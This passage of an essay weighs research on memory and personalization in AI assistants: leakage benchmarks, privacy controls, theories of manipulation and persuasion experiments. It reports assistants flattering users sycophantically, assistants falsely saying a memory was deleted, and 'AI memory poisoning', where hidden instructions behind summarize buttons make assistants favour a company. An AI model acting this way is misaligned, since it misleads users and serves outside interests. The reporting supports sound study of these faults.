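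Part of the drop is built into the comparison. A model without a memory has no personal facts to bring up, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 99.94 on unrelated questions was to be expected. But this does not fully explain why the score fell to 37.97 with MemU. The repetition score is more doubtful, because someone who asks several questions about the same hobby may be glad that the answers share a starting point. No user was reported as saying how any of these replies felt. Hu and colleagues infer from older research on advertising and recommendations that people would find them intrusive.

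Hu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. First, the memory systems nearly always retrieved something. Even when a question was unrelated to the stored memories, they returned many entries, most of which bore little resemblance to it. Second, the models gave those entries too much weight. As a language model generates a reply, it assigns attention, a numerical weight, to each part of its context. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what causes an output, but this result is consistent with how the models behaved.

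A stricter search would deal with the cook's question about HTTP, but not with the baiting items, where the memories that MemU retrieved were about 80% similar to the question and still did not belong in the answer. A designer who wants an assistant to use only relevant facts therefore needs to test for more than a matching subject, which the socks and the marathon also have.

Hu and colleagues then tried five existing fixes, which either have the model assess the retrieved memories before answering or condense them first. The most effective raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0%, but often lowered LoCoMo scores, by up to 8.5%, because the models became worse at using facts they did need. Gentler fixes kept recall steady but improved OP-Bench scores by at most 6.7%.

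### Newer models and tidier memories

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including several leading ones from late 2025. Each of its 500 cases pairs a question with up to 16 memories, which the researchers put in the model's context much as some assistants do. In 200 cases, the model might wrongly bring a memory from one area of life into an answer about another. Another 200 test whether a stored belief or trait makes the model agree with the user when it should be objective. The last 100 require the model to use a memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring all of them.

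The median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 97% of the sycophancy cases. The table shows a selection of the failure rates.

| Model | Irrelevant memory leaked in | Sycophantic answer | Useful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
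| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | 91% | 100% | 12% |

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that trip models up, and they counted a leakage or sycophancy case as failed if any one of three replies went wrong, so Grok 4's 86% is not its failure rate in ordinary conversations. The differences between models are more informative, and on leakage they support the design view. Some models leak in 4% of hard cases and others in 91%, so leakage can't be an unavoidable result of having a memory. Claude Opus 4.5 kept most irrelevant facts out and hardly ever missed a useful one. Across the 18 models, leaking less was only weakly correlated with missing more useful facts.

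Changing the memory system around a given model seems to involve a harsher trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving the model only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0% to 60%, average leakage fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so memory was effectively switched off. Having a second language model choose the memories worked better: leakage fell to 31%, while failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19% to 27%.

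In August 2026, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues reported a simpler improvement in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They changed only the layout of the memories, grouping them under headings such as health, employment and finance instead of giving the model one long list. In their best version, a language model could add its own headings, such as family. Across seven models, this version reduced leakage on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from 56.2%. Of the models the paper singles out, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved the most, with leakage falling from 69% to 55%. Across the seven models, failures to use a helpful memory also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%.

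Claude and Gemini already sort memories by topic, though this experiment tested neither product's memory feature. Sorting this way brings a modest gain and works least well for facts that fit several topics. Nadia's job loss could go under employment or finance, and a question about a laptop might reasonably touch on both.

Tidying did almost nothing for sycophancy, which averaged 96.5% before and about 95% after. An assistant that agrees too readily may be using a memory that is perfectly relevant to the subject, so sorting facts by relevance doesn't address the fault. (How often memory makes assistants flatter people in everyday use is a separate matter from how often they fail a test built to provoke it.)

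### Controls that few people use

Even a perfect relevance filter would have let the assistant mention Nadia's lost job. She might not have wanted to hear about it, and only she could know that. Developers therefore also offer controls, so that users can decide what the assistant may mention.

In practice, the assistant mostly chooses what to remember about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories saved by ChatGPT's original "bio" tool. They came from the accounts of 80 people who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. Only 4% of the memories followed a message with an explicit request, such as "remember" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed some indirect requests, but not enough to change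 the overall result.

OpenAI's policy allowed ChatGPT to save useful details unprompted, and a tool that asked permission every time would become a nuisance. What ChatGPT saved is harder to reconcile with the policy's statement that it would not volunteer to remember sensitive information. About a third of participants had something about their health in memory. Of the entries, 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. One entry noted a fear of failure in big career decisions. The 28% is approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

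Most of the memories were accurate, or at least came from what people had typed. A language model classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing the user's own messages and 9% as having weak support or none. When someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", the assistant saved a memory that they like Nirvana, which is a small and probably correct inference.

Users could have deleted any saved memory they disliked, but many didn't know the list of memories existed. In the field study by Wang and colleagues, 68% of ChatGPT users were unaware of saved memories, as were 55% of those who had some. Asking the chatbot didn't reliably reveal what it had stored either. Among people who had entered their name in the custom instructions, 39% got the reply that ChatGPT did not know their name.

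To see how closely people guard these memories, the same researchers then asked the 238 ChatGPT users who had any to share them, and offered a random half an extra $0.40. Without the extra money 21% agreed, and with it 44% did. The shared files included detailed health histories, illegal drug use, and facts about friends and children. Everyone had to open the memory page anyway, so Wang and colleagues doubt that effort alone explains the reluctance of those not offered the extra money. They see the result as a case of the privacy paradox.

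The result is less damning than it sounds, because more than half of those offered the money still refused, and trusting university researchers once is different from letting a company use the same facts indefinitely. But at the study's pay rate, $0.40 was worth two minutes' work. If so little money can double the number of people who hand over such material, their choices about it are not very settled, which weakens the case for a remedy that depends on each user choosing well. *Personalization Double Binds* concludes that no control now available to individuals is reliable, and looks to changes in how companies and regulators handle personalization.

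### What people do when they feel in control

Two experiments suggest that control can nevertheless change how people respond. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) describes the first. In spring 2010, a charity that pays for girls in East Africa to attend secondary school was testing advertisements on Facebook. It aimed them at graduates of 20 colleges and fans of 19 celebrities, and randomly varied whether the wording revealed this targeting. One version began "As a fan of [celebrity], you know that strong women matter", and the other left out the celebrity. The ads reached 1.2 million people and drew 1,995 clicks.

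Midway through the test, after heavy criticism in the press, Facebook replaced more than 170 privacy options with a much simpler control and made it easier to keep personal information from outside apps. It did not change how advertisers could use people's data to target or word their ads. Before the change, ads that named the celebrity or college did rather worse than those that didn't. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely as before to click on the ads that named the celebrity or college, while the response to the other targeted ads did not change significantly.

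In the 2013 working paper, Tucker explains this by reactance, which is resistance to a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. An ad that shows the advertiser knows something about you can feel like pressure, and a sense of control relieves the feeling. The results support this explanation, since the improvement was greater when the ad used a rarer fact, such as a fondness for a little-known celebrity, and in groups more inclined to use privacy settings.

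The charity randomized the wording, but Facebook introduced the controls for everyone at once, amid much publicity. Tucker accounted for news coverage and found no sign that Facebook's users or their habits had changed enough to explain the result. The new policy may still have raised trust in Facebook generally, which is not quite the same as feeling in control. A follow-up online survey, in which some respondents felt in control of their information and others didn't, produced the same pattern.

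The second experiment comes closer to AI assistants. In *When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), Cheng Chen and colleagues had people consult a doctor by online chat. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 participants made two visits about two weeks apart. The researchers told them that the doctor was a human, an AI, or a human with AI assistance, but all the replies were scripted. At the first visit, the doctor asked about things like diet, sleep, work and favourite activities. At the second, the doctor either recalled the patient's medical or social details or asked to be reminded of them.

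Patients were more satisfied with the AI doctor when it recalled social details such as their job or hobbies, because they felt it had made an effort to know them. This was true only if they also had control over their privacy. Patients seemed to need neither the recall nor the control to feel close to the human doctor. The study measured satisfaction after a scripted chat, so it doesn't show whether patients would have followed the advice more closely.

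Half the patients were given control at the end of the second visit, when they could choose whether to put the visit on record and save their information to the platform. By then the doctor had already used what it remembered, so the choice affected what would happen to the information later but could not have prevented the recall that patients were about to rate.

### Removing the problem or calming people

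In both experiments, control made people more receptive to personalization without changing how their data was used, apparently by calming them. Facebook's advertisers could do what they had done before, and the AI doctor recalled the same details whether or not a save option followed.

Facebook's users may have had good reason to calm down. The company did give them more power over some of their information, and a company that gives up some power offers a little evidence of good faith. If creepiness comes from uncertainty about intentions, as McAndrew and Koehnke propose, such evidence should reduce it. But if an assistant intrudes by breaking a norm, giving users a choice about something else doesn't make up for that. And any Facebook user who relaxed because they thought advertisers had lost access to information about their tastes was mistaken.

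Some controls do change what the assistant can do. A temporary chat leaves stored memories out of the conversation, so the assistant can't bring them up. Dash and colleagues built a prototype on the same principle, which warns people when a message is likely to reveal something sensitive and offers another wording. It would turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In their tests, more than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. But the assistant then doesn't know that the user wants to quit, and might give a worse answer.

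Other controls may change little beyond what the user sees. If Nadia pressed ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button, she would probably stop hearing about her lost job, but ChatGPT could still have access to that information when it recommended a laptop, a loan or a holiday. A good test of the button would compare the advice she got before and after pressing it with the advice given to an otherwise identical user who had never mentioned losing a job. Her satisfaction would be a poor test.

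The design view is convincing about the coffee shops and the socks. Nobody wants those answers, and the differences between models on PersistBench suggest that developers can prevent many of them. The view is less convincing about Nadia's laptop, because the obvious improvement is to recommend the battery and say nothing about her job. She would then be unable to tell that the assistant had taken her job loss into account, or whether it had done so for her benefit or for a seller's.

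## The view that personal cues are a means of manipulation

People who suspect manipulation think that using a person's name, recalling something she confided or adopting a familiar tone makes her more likely to follow advice without giving her any better reason to, and that this works best when she doesn't notice. They would therefore say the problem gets worse when the assistant stops mentioning Nadia's job, though a designer may consider it solved. Whether they are right depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

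### Three definitions

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. When someone persuades you with arguments or incentives, or coerces you by leaving you only one acceptable option, you know what they are doing. A manipulator steers your decision in a way that you aren't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation, but manipulators usually also exploit a weakness, such as a common bias or a moment of low confidence, and this works better when they target one person's particular weaknesses.

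An influence can be in full view and still be hidden in this sense. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets aren't manipulative, because smokers can guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to print them, hoping smokers would turn to drink, the public could rightly feel manipulated by the same pictures. Manipulation needn't be harmful either. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who worries about gaining weight. Friends post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing this person will see them, and the person makes the better decision not to drink. The friends have still manipulated the martini lover.

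In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation by the state of mind that the influencer means to produce. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, Noggle thinks there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulation is an attempt to make someone fall short of them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and a jealousy that the facts don't warrant. Noggle goes by the influencer's own idea of what is fitting, so someone who frightens you about a danger they sincerely believe in isn't manipulating you, even if they are wrong. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard.

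Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants a person to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. The person may well have good reasons. For example, parents manipulate a small child if they know why the child should do as they ask but use whatever method works. Klenk suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible.

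He developed this definition because he thinks manipulation can be obvious to its target. In one of his examples, Zaire, a marketing expert, sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She had no plans for children, yet she begins to have doubts, even though she knows exactly how the targeting works and that the advertisers are after money. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation. They say that the target in similar cases, such as a blatant guilt trip, has been either coerced or moved by bad reasons. Neither description fits Zaire very well, because nobody has forced her to do anything and "bad reasons" leaves out the advertisers' part in giving her those reasons.

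### Verdicts on the four replies

To apply the definitions to Nadia's replies, suppose the company tested each personal cue and found that it made people more likely to take the assistant's advice. Suppose also that the company kept each cue for that reason alone and didn't tell its users.

| Reply | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | No |
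| With her name | Yes, because she takes it for politeness | Only if the company thinks the extra trust is unwarranted | Yes |
| With her lost job | No, because she can see why it is there | No, because it draws her attention to something that matters | Yes, because the company would have used it even if it were irrelevant |
| In her own tone | Yes, and she may not notice it at all | Only if the company thinks the extra trust is unwarranted | Yes |

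The definitions disagree most clearly about the lost job, which is a good reason to choose the cheaper option and which the assistant mentions openly. Under Klenk's definition, the reply is manipulative only because of how the company chose it. The same reply would not be manipulative if the assistant had mentioned the job because it bore on the decision. That seems harsh, since Nadia would read the same words and benefit equally either way. But a company that keeps whatever works will eventually use a fact that isn't a good reason.

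Disclosure matters more on some definitions of manipulation than on others. If a notice beside the chat explained that the assistant uses names because they make people more compliant, the influence would no longer be hidden, so it would not count as manipulation on definitions that require hidden influence. Klenk would still call it manipulation, because using someone's name doesn't reveal a reason to buy a battery.

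The version that doesn't mention her job could reverse some of these verdicts. If Nadia assumes that anyone would get the same advice, something she can't see is shaping her decision. Susser and colleagues might count that as manipulation even if the advice is good for her, as in the case of the martini lover. Noggle's definition gives no grounds for calling it manipulation as long as the beliefs she forms about batteries and laptops are true.

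All this assumes that someone chose the cues for their effect, but often nobody may have. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies, so a model could learn to match its users' tone simply because raters liked it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires someone to intend the hidden influence, so this case would not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases or votes. It might end up using methods that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would say that such software manipulates only in a loose sense, while others would blame a designer who took too little care. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* presents a later version of Klenk's view that avoids the difficulty by considering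 what an influence is for, whether or not anyone intended it.

### From warmth to trust

The case against personal cues can be put as an argument with three premises:

1. A name, a recalled confidence or a matched tone signals that the assistant cares about the user.
2. The signal makes the user trust the assistant more, although it is no evidence that the advice is reliable.
3. The extra trust serves someone else's interest, such as the company's or an advertiser's.

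If all three are true, users follow advice without good reason and somebody else benefits, which comes close to manipulation under any of the definitions.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) supports the first two premises. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, mapped the ways a language model might persuade people. Under "trust and rapport" they list politeness, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy, claims to share the user's interests, and remarks about the relationship, such as simulated empathy. They cite the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who observed that people are more inclined to agree to requests from someone they like, and that similarity helps build trust. They also argue that AI systems have no emotions and can't form bonds, so a reply that seems to come from a friend risks deceiving the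 user about what is behind it.

The evidence is weaker than the list suggests. El-Sayed and colleagues chose their mechanisms through a literature review and workshops with academics, and much of the research they cite concerns robots, older computer programs or conversations between people. One study they cite found that people enjoyed an interaction more when the machine mimicked them, but this doesn't show that they took its advice. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that praise and shared interests need more research.

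They also distinguish between kinds of personal cues. They rank six mechanisms by risk of harm, though they call the ranking "not an exact science". "Personalisation", which includes remembering facts about the user and using personal details, ranks lowest. Trust and rapport are in the middle, and deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting are at the top. Personalization ranks low because it can make honest arguments better. For example, someone with a history of burnout has particular reasons to take a break from work, and a good adviser would mention them. The danger comes when a model combines personal information with a manipulative technique, such as using scare tactics on a user known to be anxious.

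A relevant memory can be evidence of better advice, which is a problem for the second premise. Patients, for example, have good reason to prefer a doctor who remembers their allergies. The premise is more plausible when the cue has nothing to do with the question. Knowing Nadia's name or copying her "lol" doesn't make an assistant better informed about laptops. The scripted AI doctor's recall of patients' hobbies is another example, since hobbies have little bearing on most diagnoses. It also supports the first premise, because patients took it as a sign of effort.

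### Whose interest the trust serves

The third premise is that AI companies will come under the same financial pressures that shaped social media, as Miranda Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. Bogen worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. AI companies must raise enormous sums for computing power, so they need new ways to make money. They will also hold detailed records of their users' work, health and relationships. Bogen expects them to use these records to steer people towards buying sponsored products, adopting favoured political views or spending more time with the assistant.

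Personalization is profitable even without advertising. Language models all work in much the same way, so customers can easily leave when a competitor releases a better one. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over two years is harder to give up, and Bogen thinks companies collect user data partly for this reason. Tools that transfer one assistant's saved memories to another make switching somewhat easier.

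OpenAI's pilot of ads in ChatGPT passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of its launch, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026). When OpenAI announced the ads in January 2026, it promised to label them and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers. If it keeps that promise, advertisers benefit from users' trust in ChatGPT without writing its advice.

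The commercial motive is real, but it doesn't prove that any company designed its assistant's use of names or memories to sell things. Bogen's essay is about incentives and doesn't document a case. The clearest attempts to exploit memory have come from outsiders. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described "AI memory poisoning", which Columbia Journalism Review summarizes. Companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicked, the assistant helped with the page, but the hidden instructions also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, though these counts don't show how many users got altered recommendations. A planted memory would be manipulation on all three definitions, since it is hidden, is meant to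 create unearned trust, and gives the user no reason to prefer the product.

Using a personal fact could turn pressure into manipulation. Before chatbots, Uber told drivers who were trying to log off that they were, for instance, $10 away from earning $330. Susser and colleagues don't consider this manipulative, because drivers could see what Uber was doing and the messages weren't closely targeted, but they would worry if Uber secretly matched the earnings target to a driver's unpaid bills. An assistant that knew Nadia had lost her job could do something similar by suggesting a loan in the week her rent was due.

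### Why an unnoticed cue could be worse than a creepy one

When the assistant brings up her job, Nadia is at least on her guard. She can ask herself why it mentioned the job, discount the advice or look for a second opinion. Susser and colleagues think this awareness is the crucial difference between open and hidden influence. People who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, and the decision remains their own. If they don't notice the influence, they can't take it into account, and they may believe they decided for their own reasons when the decision partly reflects someone else's.

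A lack of complaints therefore does little to reassure people who hold this view. Suppose a company tests dozens of ways of using personal information and drops every one that users find creepy. It will keep the harmless conveniences, but also any cues that affect people without their noticing. The assistant could become more manipulative while its satisfaction scores improve, without anyone having intended it.

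This argument shows that people would find it hard to resist influence they don't notice, but not that such influence is strong. A cue too faint to notice may also be too faint to change a decision. Zaire's case also suggests that noticing a cue doesn't always protect people. Someone could find an assistant's familiarity creepy and still be easier to persuade because of it.

Klenk also objects to the requirement that manipulation be hidden. If an influence stops being manipulation once its target sees through it, then whether manipulation has occurred depends on how alert the target was. Governments might conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks instead of stopping companies from using them. Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, because they also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can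 be at fault for using such a strategy even if an alert user notices it.

### What happens when people find out

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot that wove personalized product ads into its answers. The researchers assigned each of 179 participants to a version with no ads, labelled ads or unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and gave higher ratings to the replies with unlabelled ads. Once the researchers disclosed the ads, participants found them manipulative and intrusive, and trusted the replies less.

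Critics of hidden cues would predict this pattern. People who had rated the replies well objected once they learned that the replies contained ads, so their earlier ratings didn't show that they would have agreed to the ads. But no group in the experiment saw ads that weren't personalized, so it can't separate the effect of personalization from that of disguised advertising. The ratings also don't show whether the ads would sell anything.

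Tang and colleagues also noticed that participants tried to change their privacy settings by asking the chatbot instead of using the disclosure. People seem to expect an assistant to handle such requests in conversation. In tests by Bogen's team, assistants sometimes deleted a memory on request, but at other times they reported that it was gone and only further questioning revealed that they still had it. A reader of the essay tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and couldn't. xAI had instructed its assistant, Grok, never to confirm that it had forgotten something. An assistant that wrongly claims to have forgotten a fact misleads its user about what might be influencing the next answer.

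The other study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In 2024, as Ireri recounts, researchers from the University of Zurich used a language model to write replies there. A second model inferred each person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the first could tailor its arguments. The people who received the replies didn't know they were in an experiment. When the forum's users found out, the backlash led the researchers to decide not to publish, although their preliminary results suggested that the replies were highly persuasive.

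The definitions also lead to different conclusions in this case. People on r/ChangeMyView want to hear arguments, and the model supplied them. If the arguments were sound, then on Noggle's definition the tailoring alone didn't manipulate anyone. On the hidden-influence definition it probably did, since a reader would assume that the reply came from a person who had read the post, not from software that had profiled the post's author. The users' anger doesn't settle whether the tailoring was manipulative, because they could also object to the profiling itself, the undisclosed use of AI, and the researchers' failure to ask for consent. If the researchers had been open about the experiment, the same tailored arguments might have annoyed very few people.

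### The objection from ordinary courtesy

Waiters learn the names of their regulars, doctors ask after patients' children, and most people adjust how they speak to suit their listener. These habits don't prove that the waiter's recommendation is sound or that the doctor is competent. But if an assistant manipulates people by using their names, then it seems that these ordinary courtesies are manipulative too.

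Philosophers have made the same point against broad definitions of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of dressing up for a date or an interview, which is meant to create an impression but reveals little about what the person is normally like. Few people would call that manipulation. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is often benign and even valuable, and that romance may depend on a fair amount of it. Shlomo Cohen accepts that soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier is manipulation, and concludes that manipulation isn't typically bad. If Cohen is right, calling a friendly chatbot manipulative isn't much of a criticism unless critics explain what is wrong with this particular kind of manipulation.

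One reply is that courtesy isn't hidden. Everyone knows that people dress up for interviews, and interviewers allow for it. People can rely on their usual assumptions about why a waiter is friendly, to use the terms Susser and colleagues apply to cigarette warnings. Users have had only a few years to form such assumptions about AI assistants, and may not know whether a warm tone comes from a deliberate decision, a quirk of training or their own custom instructions. This reply will weaken as people get used to assistants.

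Another argument, made by Tarsney in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, is that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons for special caution: a model can adjust its approach with each message, a long exchange allows it to change someone's mind in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes. A waiter who charms customers, by contrast, influences only one table at a time and may be supervised by a manager.

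A critic could also point out that human courtesy is usually some evidence of caring. A doctor who remembers a patient's children has made some effort, which suggests that the patient matters to her. An assistant retrieves the same fact with almost no effort, so the same gesture is much weaker evidence. The contrast isn't perfect, since a hotel receptionist can read a guest's name off a screen, but most guests know that and don't mistake it for affection.

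Patricia Greenspan's suggestion, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is probably the most useful here. She thinks that when manipulation is wrong, it is because it violates the terms of a particular relationship. People expect a car dealer to flatter them, but would feel betrayed by a financial adviser who did it to earn a commission. An assistant presents itself as an adviser. If it uses Nadia's name to be pleasant, the courtesy objection succeeds and it is hard to see what she could complain about, but the objection fails if her name is there because it makes people buy sponsored laptops. The reply would look the same in both cases, so she can't tell from the conversation why the assistant used her name.

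### What the law and the companies' own rules require

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the ban from a 2023 draft, and its main conditions survive in the final law. The ban applies only to systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The aim or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made, and that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because the effect is enough, good intentions alone don't exempt a company from the ban.

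These conditions exclude nearly everything in Nadia's case. Even if the casual tone tricked her into buying a laptop she didn't need, losing a few hundred euros is unlikely to count as significant harm. An assistant that used someone's despair to push them into ruinous debt would be much more likely to meet the conditions. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. The law therefore covers much less than any of the philosophers' definitions, which have no threshold for harm.

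The companies' rules for their models are broader, though they are promises rather than laws. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public guide to model behavior, OpenAI said that a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counted psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts as steering, and also told the models not to flatter people.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude comes closer to the philosophers' concerns. Under it, Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's ideal for emotions. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign that something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may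 not turn it against users' basic interests by having it manipulate them. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it provides real value, not out of compulsion, which bears on Bogen's worry about assistants that are hard to leave.

Both documents mainly govern what the model does with the material it is given. The company's product staff decide whether that material includes the user's name, which memories to add and where to show ads. A model could follow its instructions and still be part of a product that uses the model's friendliness to keep people paying.

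## The view that tailoring adds little persuasive power

Sceptics accept that AI assistants can change people's minds, but they think assistants do it mainly with arguments and information that would work on almost anyone. They think fitting the message to the individual usually adds little, whereas people who suspect manipulation assume that personal touches work. If the plain reply would have convinced Nadia to replace her battery anyway, then mentioning her lost job may have annoyed her without influencing her.

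The opposing fear grew out of political microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals or small groups of voters. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, warned of a "manipulation machine" that could infer people's personalities from text and aim political ads at each person's vulnerabilities without human help. Their experiments gave the idea some support. Sceptics rely on later, much larger experiments in which people talked with chatbots instead of reading ads.

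### Tailoring beside other ways to persuade

The main evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' average opinions afterwards.

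The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting score and written explanation. In the other two, they added nine more details, including age, gender, education and party, and used them either to train the model or to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that untailored chatbots moved opinions by 8.5 points on average and that tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The added effect is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the effect without tailoring. No kind of tailoring added more than one point in any of the experiments. The table compares tailoring with other changes that the researchers tested.

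| Change to the chatbot | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring to the participant | 0.43 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
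| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Tailoring added the least persuasive power of the methods compared, though not always by much. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, choosing among drafts helped only slightly more than tailoring did. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage, presumably for reasons unrelated to politics, and this difference affected persuasion about eight times as much as knowing the participant's age, party and opinions.

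Hackenburg and colleagues think that information explains most of these differences. When they told the March version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two of the methods most focused on the listener did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, in which the persuader connects the case to the listener's values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

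When the researchers asked the March version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up produced more of them but no more persuasion. They look more like a side effect of asking for so many claims. Someone sceptical about tailoring can still be alarmed by this. A model that a company has tuned to persuade, whether or not its claims are true, would count as manipulative under Klenk's definition even if it knew nothing about the user.

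The small figure for tailoring measures only what advance information about a person adds to a chatbot that is already responding to them. The untailored chatbot in these experiments could read everything the participant typed and answer their objections. Much of what the tailored chatbot received in advance, such as the participant's reasons for their view, probably came up in the untailored conversation anyway.

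It is less clear how much responding to the person matters in itself. Conversation was more persuasive than a fixed message by about three points or more, but a nine-minute chat can also include more claims than a 200-word message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

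### A benefit that vanished with a control group

Tailoring is easy to overestimate, as the history of another large project shows. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people discuss an election with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates, starting with experiments in the United States in 2024. They then searched the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies and found that personalized replies, politeness and facts were among those associated with larger changes of opinion.

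Referees objected to this in the reviews published with the paper, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One pointed out that the evidence was only correlational. A participant who talks freely about their life gives a chatbot more to personalize, and may also be more open to changing their mind. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, noted that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be respectful and factual and to connect with its partner. The results therefore can't show what would have happened under different instructions.

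The final paper includes the missing comparison, in an experiment with 2,118 people on the 2025 Polish presidential election. Some participants used the usual chatbot, others used one that didn't personalize, and others used one that had to avoid facts, evidence and reasoned argument. With the usual chatbot, people who heard the case for Karol Nawrocki ended up favoring him by 9.9 points more on a 100-point scale than people who heard the case for his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. Removing personalization reduced this gap by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant, while removing facts, evidence and reasoned argument reduced it by 7.7 points.

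The Polish experiment also addresses a gap in the account by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose link between claims and persuasion could have reflected something else about the instructions. When the researchers instructed the chatbot not to use facts, most of the effect disappeared. But the instruction also ruled out reasoning, and a chatbot that isn't allowed to give reasons is at a serious disadvantage in a debate.

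The confidence interval for personalization runs from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 2.9, so the Polish data alone can't rule out that personalization produced more than half of the effect. The more precise estimate from the British experiments makes that unlikely, at least for opinions.

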